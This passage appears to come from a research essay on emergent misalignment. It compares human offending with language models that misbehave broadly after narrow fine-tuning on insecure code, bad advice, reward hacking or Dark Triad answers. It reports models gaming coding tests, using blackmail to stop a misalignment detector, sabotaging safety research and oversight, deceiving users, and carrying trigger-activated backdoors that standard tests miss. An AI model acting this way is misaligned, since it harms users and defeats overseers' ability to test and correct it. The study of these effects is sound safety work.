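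Ferguson and her coauthors coded whether the earlier and later behaviors belonged to the same area of morality. After a bad act, the increase in good behavior was about as large in a different area (0.30 standard deviations) as in the same one (0.22). The paper does not give separate figures for a bad act followed by a different kind of bad act, and such figures would be very imprecise because there were only 18 results on later bad behavior.

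The closest tests ask people to recall anything unethical they have done and then let them cheat. In one study that Ferguson and her coauthors describe, people cheated more than others if they thought about the act in terms of abstract values, and less if they thought about its concrete consequences. But remembering a past wrong may not affect people the way committing a new one does. Garrett and colleagues did not test whether people who told increasingly large lies about pennies also became more willing to steal.

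## What happens when a language model is trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior?

Some models start to misbehave in ways that have nothing to do with the training. After being trained on insecure code, GPT-4o misbehaved in about 20% of its answers to unrelated questions, and the newer GPT-4.1 did so in about 50%. Many smaller models hardly changed.

Unlike research on offenders, these experiments can test spillover directly. Researchers train identical copies of a model on different examples and compare the results, so a large and repeatable difference between the copies must come from the examples. Researchers agree much less about why the misbehavior spreads, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tests models for eight kinds of misaligned behavior, describes that question as contested.

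### Insecure code and the control experiments

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on answers that consisted only of code and did not warn the user about its security holes. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests.

To see whether anything else had changed, the researchers asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In one answer, the model recommended a hitman to a user who complained about a husband. In another, it claimed that AI should enslave humans. An unmodified copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harmfulness, and the researchers discarded answers that made no sense.

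The 20% figure comes from questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were striking. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance.

Betley and colleagues trained other copies of the model to find out which feature of the examples mattered. Copies trained to write secure code did not become malicious, so training on code alone does not cause the effect.

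Other copies learned to comply with harmful requests, but did not show the same malice when answering ordinary questions. The models trained on insecure code did roughly the reverse, since they usually still refused openly harmful requests. A single scale from good to bad conduct would therefore describe neither kind of model well.

The most informative control used the same insecure code but had the user ask for security holes for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this version did not give the malicious answers. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself.

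They also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

The training examples need not be code. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 15,000 number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil. Many contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained model gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training examples.

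### Which models does it affect?

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the code experiment on four models, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba's Qwen series. The table shows the models' average scores on the eight questions, where 100 is the best behavior.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
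| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 89 | 84 | 54 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every model's score. Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, and for Qwen3-235B this effect accounts for about a third of the drop seen with insecure code. Part of the damage in these two models seems to come from fine-tuning of any kind.

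Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 publicly available models that anyone can modify. They asked each model to finish 240 sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model ended the friendship when trained on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun when trained on insecure code. They counted a model as affected only if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

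By this standard, only two of the 12 models were affected in both of their training runs, and three more were affected in one. The two affected in both runs had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Larger models were generally more affected (r = 0.67).

Training on other kinds of bad examples also makes smaller models broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues describe a study by Edward Turner and coauthors that trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Insecure code may produce the effect only weakly in small models, which would explain much of Schreiber and Goldstein's negative result.

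Outside researchers can't easily run these experiments on the newest commercial models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, is the largest frontier model that customers can fine-tune through OpenAI's public service. The effect increased from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, so later models might be affected at least as much, but two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

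### Does training change the model's character?

One explanation is that the training changes which character the model plays. In the "persona selection model", as Costa and Vicente describe it, a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of people from its training text, and later training makes it play one of them, a helpful assistant. A malicious character is more likely than a competent assistant to write code with a hidden flaw, so fine-tuning on such code moves the model toward malicious characters, who would also give malicious advice on unrelated subjects such as marriage.

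Suppose a model puts 99% of its weight on an honest assistant, who leaves an undisclosed security flaw in 1% of programs, and 1% on a malicious character, who does so in 50%. If training worked like updating a belief on new evidence, one such program would raise the malicious character's weight to 34%, and a second would raise it to 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would write it, and the weight would stay at 1%. Real training need not follow this rule, but the example shows why the user's request could matter so much.

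The calculation resembles the one for the hundred invented people, in which learning that someone had done A raised the probability that he was risk-prone from 20% to 71%. There, the evidence changed an observer's estimate but not the person. If this explanation is right, the estimate in a language model also determines how the model behaves, so changing the estimate changes the behavior.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on wrong advice about health, law, car repair and several other subjects also produced broad misbehavior. They then compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, before and after this training. A sparse autoencoder separated the activations into 2.1 million features, many of which correspond to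 a recognizable idea.

The feature with the strongest influence on misbehavior, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made such answers less common. Because the researchers changed the feature directly, this is better evidence of its influence than a correlation would be.

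OpenAI researchers trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, by rewarding it for wrong answers. Its reasoning then sometimes mentioned a character other than its usual one, such as a "bad boy persona". The training gave the model only a score and no malicious text to copy, so it probably already had some representation of such characters.

Nadaf (2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*) tested whether that representation exists before the bad training begins. He ran the same responses through an unmodified 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once with the speaker described beforehand as reckless and once as careful. Because the responses were identical, any difference in the model's activations came from the description of the speaker. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, and he used them to define a small set of directions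 in the activations, a "persona subspace".

Nadaf then removed this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the untouched model made 45.4% of its answers misaligned at the highest usable strength, and a random addition had no effect.

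This is strong evidence that the misbehavior spreads through something already in the model. But the removal also eliminated the bad advice that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so Nadaf can't tell whether he removed a tendency toward misconduct or the ability to portray a bad character. When he removed the subspace only after training, while the model was answering, about a third of the misalignment disappeared. Other parts of the model may therefore sustain the misbehavior once it exists, or removing the subspace later may just be a weaker intervention.

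He also found that the control, training on insecure code that users had requested, did not reduce misalignment in his model. Judges rated 4.5 to 8.0% of answers as misaligned after this training, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% after training on unrequested insecure code. Both rates are low, but they suggest that the effect of apparent intention, which was clear in GPT-4o, may not extend to small models.

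### Other explanations for the spread

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the bad behavior spreads through ordinary generalization from the training examples. If so, the spread should be strongest on questions that the original model processes in much the same way as those examples.

Researchers took 822 questions that people had put to chatbots and, before fine-tuning each model, measured how far its activations for each question were from its average activations for the training examples. After fine-tuning, they scored the model's answers for "evilness". Questions closer to the training examples tended to get more evil answers. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, compared with only −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

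The prediction is impressive because it uses only information from before the training. The −0.73 is somewhat inflated, though, because it comes from the best-performing layer of each model. Human raters also agreed only moderately with the model that assigned the scores (a correlation of 0.60).

Li and colleagues also rewrote training examples in a different format while keeping the content, such as by turning bad medical advice into code that returned the same advice. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. If training changed only the model's character, it isn't obvious why the format would matter so much.

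They make two further arguments against a general evil persona. First, when they told the original models to be evil, the answers became more evil on average than after fine-tuning, but distance from the training examples no longer consistently predicted which answers became more evil. Second, a direction in the activations that produced misbehavior in one model did not always do so in another. In a model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own misalignment direction lowered the figure to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

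These results are hard to reconcile with a single switch that turns every model evil in the same way, but they are compatible with a persona that appears more readily in some contexts than in others. Distance predicts which questions will draw a bad answer, but it doesn't explain why training on faulty code should lead to praise of dictators instead of just careless answers. The persona explanation accounts for this better.

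*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the components of several models by how much they contributed to misalignment and found that three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every model. This is evidence that the models share some internal mechanisms, though not necessarily that they share a character.

Another explanation is that broad bad behavior is easier to learn. A model can fit examples of bad medical advice by giving bad advice in general. It can also fit them by giving bad advice only about medicine, but then it must learn to treat medicine differently from other topics. According to Li and colleagues, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and two coauthors argued in 2026 that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment limited to one task.

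Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some support for the explanation that broad misbehavior is easier for a model to learn than narrow misbehavior. They varied the training schedule to look for a solution that fit the narrow examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and did not find a convincing one. This explanation is compatible with the persona account, since a malicious character could make the broad solution easier to learn.

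The training might also wear away a model's earlier safety training and reveal worse behavior underneath. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) points out that this would look the same from the outside as strengthening a bad character. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that behaved better at the start deteriorated more, which fits the idea that safety training wears away.

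But the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training on bad examples, and found about as much misalignment as in the safety-trained version. Betley and colleagues also saw misalignment in a Qwen model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant. That result is harder to interpret because the model answered everything with code, and some of the code could count as both insecure and malicious.

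Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to portray different characters. They asked models to fill in a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 people. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme answers 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. The model could still follow a simple instruction perfectly, so general incompetence doesn't explain the change. But the large effect of secure code suggests that part of the damage is unrelated to bad behavior.

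### Cheating on coding tests

Researchers supplied the bad examples in these experiments. A company could produce similar behavior by accident during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training reinforces those that score highly. If the scoring is flawed, the model may learn to exploit the flaw, which researchers call reward hacking.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained in flawed coding environments, under realistic conditions at Anthropic, began to misbehave elsewhere. Jose and Stastny (2026) summarize the results in *Shallow Beliefs*. The models cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When the training instructions described reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still cheated, but the misbehavior did not spread.

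Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers into its code, and the instructions hinted at these tricks.

The researchers then tested the model for other misbehavior. In one scenario, it learned that a system for detecting misaligned AI was about to be deployed, and it had information it could use as blackmail to stop the deployment. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking the law to gain a larger role.

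Models that had learned to cheat scored clearly worse on a combined measure of misalignment than models that had not, but those told that cheating was acceptable scored about the same as models that never cheated. As with the insecure code written for a class, whether the same behavior led to broader misalignment depended on what it implied.

The researchers next tried to teach the model the same idea before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in software. The model then spoke of reward hacking approvingly, even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. It scored 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The model's statements about cheating were therefore a poor predictor of how learning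 to cheat would affect it.

Results on reward hacking vary. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after a model learned to cheat on real coding tasks, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Jose and Stastny also mention a replication by Golechha and coauthors in which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit. The effect of framing has now appeared in two separate sets of experiments, but it may depend on the model and the exact wording.

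### Misbehavior that standard tests miss

Some remedies seem to work very well. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 200 harmless examples, and they no longer found misalignment in their tests. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned, on average, 93% of the insecure-code task before broad misalignment appeared, so stopping training early prevented most of the misalignment.

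Both remedies are open to doubt. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that such rapid recovery mostly vanished once they accounted for differences in answer length. Nadaf objects that the difference in length was in safe answers that Rao's team had generated, not in the data of earlier studies. Betley and colleagues reached a different conclusion about early stopping, because their own Qwen model kept improving at the task as misalignment grew. Schreiber and Goldstein also counted a model as safe if they found no significant difference, a test that could miss a small effect.

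More seriously, misbehavior can disappear from standard tests but remain in other contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on recipes in which poison appeared only in fish recipes. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

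The researchers also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they asked the model to format its answers as code, the figure was 25%, and it was still 22% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. The harmless examples seem to have taught the model when to behave well without removing the misbehavior, a boundary that is harder to learn from bad examples alone.

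Training on harmless examples afterward reduced misalignment more. After 10,000 of them, 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers were still misaligned when the question resembled a coding task, compared with 0% for the original model.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested models trained on the insecure code that users had requested for teaching. As in the original experiment, GPT-4.1 trained on that code behaved well on the standard questions. But when a question came with a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. A legitimate reason for the code did not fully prevent misalignment from spreading in GPT-4.1.

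Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be a malicious assistant, which was meant to account for the bad code. The model mostly behaved well when tested without the instruction, but harmless instructions, such as one to be a truth-seeking AI, could bring the misbehavior back. These instructions had no such effect on a model trained on secure code.

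These experiments trained the model on answers from another source, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions. When they later repeated the training instruction word for word, 12% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers. Instructions that were only similar no longer had any effect. Training on a model's own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in the smaller Qwen3-32B.

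## Does the human evidence give reason to expect narrow bad training to spread in language models?

The human evidence gives some reason to expect narrow bad training to spread in language models, though less than the clustering of crime suggests at first. The best argument is that language models learn from human writing which traits go together, so training on bad examples moves them toward a bad character. The strength of this argument depends on how people write about wrongdoers, in novels as well as in court reports. Arguments that treat a model like a person are weaker.

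### Do models have dispositions like people's?

The simplest argument is an analogy. Some people are generally more prone to misbehave than others, and models seem to have general tendencies too, so a model that learns one kind of misconduct should show others.

Some developers think the comparison with people is useful. In its post *The persona selection model*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that human-like behavior is the default for AI assistants and that the company would not know how to train one without it. The full version recommends reasoning about AI systems in human terms but leaves open how much of a model's behavior the character it plays can explain.

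Even if models have dispositions, the analogy proves little, because a general tendency can make two bad acts go together without either causing the other, as it did among the hundred invented people. Several likely causes of human clustering, such as unsupervised evenings with friends, also have no counterpart in a model.

### What a bad example implies about its author

The argument from human writing can apply even if the model doesn't resemble a person. A language model learns to predict text, and inferring what kind of author wrote the text helps it do that. If people who write one kind of malicious text also write other kinds, then evidence of malice in one place should change the model's predictions everywhere.

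Suppose that 2% of the people who write code are malicious, and that they leave a hidden security hole in 80% of their programs. The rest are ordinary programmers, who do so in 2%. Of 10,000 programs, 200 have a malicious author and 160 of those have a hole. Another 196 programs with holes come from ordinary authors. The probability that a program with a hole has a malicious author is therefore 160 / 356, or 45%. If a second program by the same author also has a hole, it rises to 97%. In general, after n such programs it is

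0.02 × 0.8ⁿ / (0.02 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.98 × 0.02ⁿ)

This works like the earlier calculation with an honest assistant and a malicious character, and both leave out carelessness, the most likely explanation for bad code. The table shows the probability that the author is malicious if 2% of authors are malicious, 18% are careless and 80% are ordinary.

| Programs with a hole | No careless authors | Careless authors leave a hole in 80% of programs | Careless authors leave a hole in 60% of programs |
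|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 9% | 11% |
| 2 | 97% | 10% | 16% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 10% | 66% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 10% | 97% |

If careless authors leave security holes as often as malicious ones, the probability that the author is malicious never exceeds 10%, however many programs there are. If careless authors leave them slightly less often, the probability starts low but keeps rising as the programs accumulate. Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples, so even a small difference between what careless and malicious people write could have been decisive.

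Carelessness is also a worse explanation when the bad examples cover several subjects. A doctor who gives bad medical advice may just be a bad doctor, but someone who gives bad advice about medicine, money, sports and code probably has another problem. Nadaf found that the same number of bad examples produced more broad misalignment when he spread them over four subjects. Neither merging the changes from separate trainings nor the variety of the examples alone could explain the full increase.

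Nadaf contrasts this "inference" account with one in which some of the training changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behavior. His measurements of the first training step give the inference account only limited support. He compared unrequested insecure code with identical code requested for teaching, and measured how strongly each pushed the model toward misaligned answers. The unrequested code pushed harder in 69% of 75 groups of questions, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both had in common. Ordinary harmless conversation pushed harder than either.

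The calculation with the programmers covers only the author's character. The model's prediction of what such a person does next depends on what it has learned about malicious people, including which kinds of antisocial behavior tend to occur together. A between-person correlation is enough for this, because text about burglars who also assault people looks much the same whether burglary leads to assault or both come from one trait.

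### Villains in the training text

The wrongdoers in a language model's training text are far from a representative sample of offenders. Only 3% of Swedish men with a conviction for non-sexual violence also had one for a sexual offense. The villain of a thriller may lie, steal, kill and plan to rule the world, and such stories are probably far more common online than accounts of men who committed one assault and stopped.

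Bad behavior seems to have spread more widely in the fine-tuned models than among people charged with computer crime in the Austrian records. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o recommended a hitman and said that AI should enslave humans. The people charged with computer crime stood out mainly for being charged with it again.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for the origin of such behavior in text in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They fine-tuned four openly available models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or computer security. The models then gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions between 17% and 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice.

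Like Wang and colleagues, they used sparse autoencoders to find features inside the models that this training had strengthened. About a fifth of the candidates they tested produced misaligned answers when strengthened directly in a well-behaved model. Strengthening one, which responds to attempts to switch an assistant into an "evil" mode, made 62% of answers from Google's Gemma 3 misaligned. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

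The researchers then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated these features most, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and the harmful use of power. The companies have not published these models' training data, so the researchers used a public collection, and the link to the real training text is indirect.

Fine-tuning the models on the documents themselves did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did, even in other models. One explanation, which fits the argument about authors, is that a tyrannical answer where the assistant normally speaks is evidence about the assistant's character, while a story about a tyrant is not. But the question-and-answer format or the typical phrasing of machine-written text may also matter for reasons unrelated to character, and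 Vetter and colleagues don't separate these possibilities.

They also found more than one kind of villainous character. The three strongest features in an older Gemma model led it to demand worship, lay down moral rules for men and women, and call for mass mobilization. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character can explain everything the language model does.

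It is also uncertain whether the bad character comes from human text. Nadaf found his persona subspace in a model that had already had assistant training, so he can't say which stage produced it. But Wang and colleagues saw misalignment in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which makes human text the more likely source.

### Training on a personality questionnaire

If models have learned which human traits go together, training on one dark trait should bring out others. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate other people). Psychologists call these the Dark Triad because they tend to occur together.

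The researchers first gave 318 people questionnaires on these traits and on empathy, along with moral dilemmas, gambling tasks and a game that rewarded lying. They then fine-tuned seven language models on items from other personality questionnaires, each paired with the most extreme answer for the trait. The Machiavellian set had only 36 items. Half the answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so a model could not fit the set by always agreeing.

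The table shows the models' average scores, from 1 to 5, on a questionnaire that shared no items with the training.

| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian answers | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissistic answers | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathic answers | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

Training on any one trait raised all three, with little sign of specialization. Every version scored highest on Machiavellianism. Training on narcissistic answers raised narcissism by 1.04 points, slightly less than it raised the other two traits.

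The effects also appeared outside questionnaires. Models trained on all three traits endorsed the harmful act in 44% of dilemmas where both rules and consequences counted against it, compared with 22% before training. Given three chances to tell a profitable lie, they lied 1.44 times on average, compared with 1.03.

The datasets were small, but this training is broader than training on insecure code, because strongly agreeing with the items on a psychopathy questionnaire describes a whole character, and writing a program with a security hole is a single act. The study therefore shows that a model trained to describe itself as bad behaves accordingly in other tests, but not that a model will generalize from one kind of bad act to a bad character. The models' training text presumably also includes psychology papers and other descriptions of psychopaths, so the models may be reproducing what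 people write about these traits.

The models match the 318 people less closely than the title of the paper's human comparison suggests. Lulla and colleagues say that pleasure at other people's suffering was the central link between the traits in their human sample, as in an earlier study. But when they repeated that study's analysis, a lack of concern for others came out as more central. Their statistical model of narcissism also predicted people's scores no better than guessing the average. The fine-tuned models had overfitted to short answers, which made them less useful in general, and nearly all the tests asked for short answers.

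### Changing a person and changing a model

Fine-tuning is an intervention, so the most relevant human studies are those in which someone changed something about a person and then observed what else changed.

The human experiments most similar to narrow fine-tuning induced people to do something wrong, and Ferguson and colleagues found that this had almost no effect on later bad behavior. On its own, that result would have led us to expect almost no spread in GPT-4o. But most participants did something mildly wrong once, while fine-tuning repeats the bad behavior thousands of times and changes the model wherever its own answer would have differed.

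In that respect, fine-tuning is more like an upbringing. The American preschool programs of the 1960s seem to have changed several kinds of conduct, but they were meant to improve children in general. Nobody has run the most relevant human experiment, which would be to raise children to commit one narrow kind of wrong and then test them on everything else.

Other evidence of spillover depends on things that a model lacks, such as a brain that nicotine can alter or a criminal record.

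The closest parallel between the human and model evidence is that an act can matter because of what it implies about the person or model that does it. Both the "don't be a cheater" experiments and the results for insecure code written on request suggest this. But the human effect was small and came from a warning given before the act. The human evidence makes the model result easier to understand, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting that result.

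### How much do the measurements show?

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers studying human-like misconduct in models often claim more than they show. Words such as "deception" carry assumptions about intent, and different studies use the same word for different things. Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence of a model's behavior, its effects and its causes. They think readers often mistake evidence of behavior for evidence of causes.

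They also show how much the measured rate of emergent misalignment depends on the scoring. When they rescored the same answers with different versions of the judge model and changed details such as whether a score exactly at the cutoff counted, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Harmless but odd training data also led to some misaligned answers. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers to other questions were misaligned. After training on strange material about excrement, 4.5% were. Research on offenders gives no reason to expect bad taste in art to go with malice. The model may have learned a stereotype linking the two, or fine-tuning on anything unusual may undo some of its earlier training. Either way, a few percent of misaligned answers after training on bad examples does not show that the badness of the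 examples mattered.

They think researchers can keep using human terms as long as each study defines them. They also answer the objection that waiting for strong evidence could be dangerous, arguing that weak evidence can justify closer monitoring as long as researchers don't describe it as settled.

### One scale of misconduct or several?

If bad training spreads through a general disposition, different kinds of misbehavior should increase together. The most systematic test of this is EMERGE, introduced in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. The researchers fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 bad datasets, then scored eight kinds of misbehavior with 3,202 questions. They left out questions on the subject of the training.

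They express each change as a share of the room the model had left to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model gives discriminatory answers to 10% of questions before training and 28% after, the shift is 0.18 / 0.90, or 0.20. For comparison, the models were also trained on good answers, almost always to the same questions.

| Misbehavior | Shift after bad answers | Shift after good answers |
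|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Made-up facts | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Hostility to humans | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Abusive content | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Dangerous content | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Flattery (agreeing with users) | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.04 | −0.02 |

Every kind of misbehavior rose after training on bad answers, while almost none rose after training on good ones. This is direct evidence of spillover, but the size of the increase varied a great deal, and help with weapons hardly rose.

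The researchers then asked how far the eight shifts form a single scale. They took the 104 combinations of model and dataset, subtracted each dataset's average, and looked for the single score that best summarizes the remaining differences. It accounted for 77.5% of the variation. A second score, mostly deception, added 9.8%, and a third, mostly weapons, added 4.1%. The effective number of dimensions is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares,

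1 / (0.775² + 0.098² + 0.041² + …) = 1.63

where eight unrelated behaviors would give about 8. The diversity index for criminal records uses the same sum of squares.

This looks like a stronger general factor than the one Donovan and Jessor found in teenagers, which explained 34 to 52% of the variation in their national samples. But the comparison is skewed, because each of the eight model scores combines many questions, and combined scores generally correlate more strongly than measures of single acts.

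More seriously, the researchers subtracted each dataset's average but not each model's. Some models changed much more than others whatever the training. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift on all eight behaviors, while Qwen3.8-27B stayed within 0.005 of zero on every one. Differences like these make all the behaviors correlate across the 104 combinations, even if the behaviors are barely related within any one model.

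Similarly, Tumminello and colleagues found a strong shared dimension even when they assigned crimes to Stockholm suspects at random. In EMERGE, a model's susceptibility to fine-tuning plays the same role as a suspect's number of offenses. Subtracting each model's average as well would show how much of the 77.5% remains.

Susceptibility may also mostly reflect how well the training worked. Judging from a small number of questions on other subjects, Qwen3.8-27B did not even learn the made-up facts and flattery that two of the datasets taught. The researchers suspect that their fine-tuning method, which adds a small trainable part to the model, left much of Qwen's unusual design untouched. Its near-zero score is therefore weak evidence that some models can learn one bad behavior without the others. Ministral, at the other extreme, lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so part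 of its apparent misconduct may be incompetence.

Models with the same overall misalignment rate could still misbehave in different ways. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates on the eight standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehavior, most often deception. This resembles Osgood and Schreck's finding that teenagers who offend equally often can lean toward violence or away from it. The teenagers' leanings lasted for years, but each model had only one training run per dataset, so another run might produce a different profile.

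Part of the separation may come from the scoring. Two other language models judged the answers, and one person labeled a sample of them as a check. Both judges agreed with that person least on deception and weapons, the two behaviors that stood apart from the general scale. Noisy scores correlate less with other scores, so deception and weapons could look more distinct than they are.
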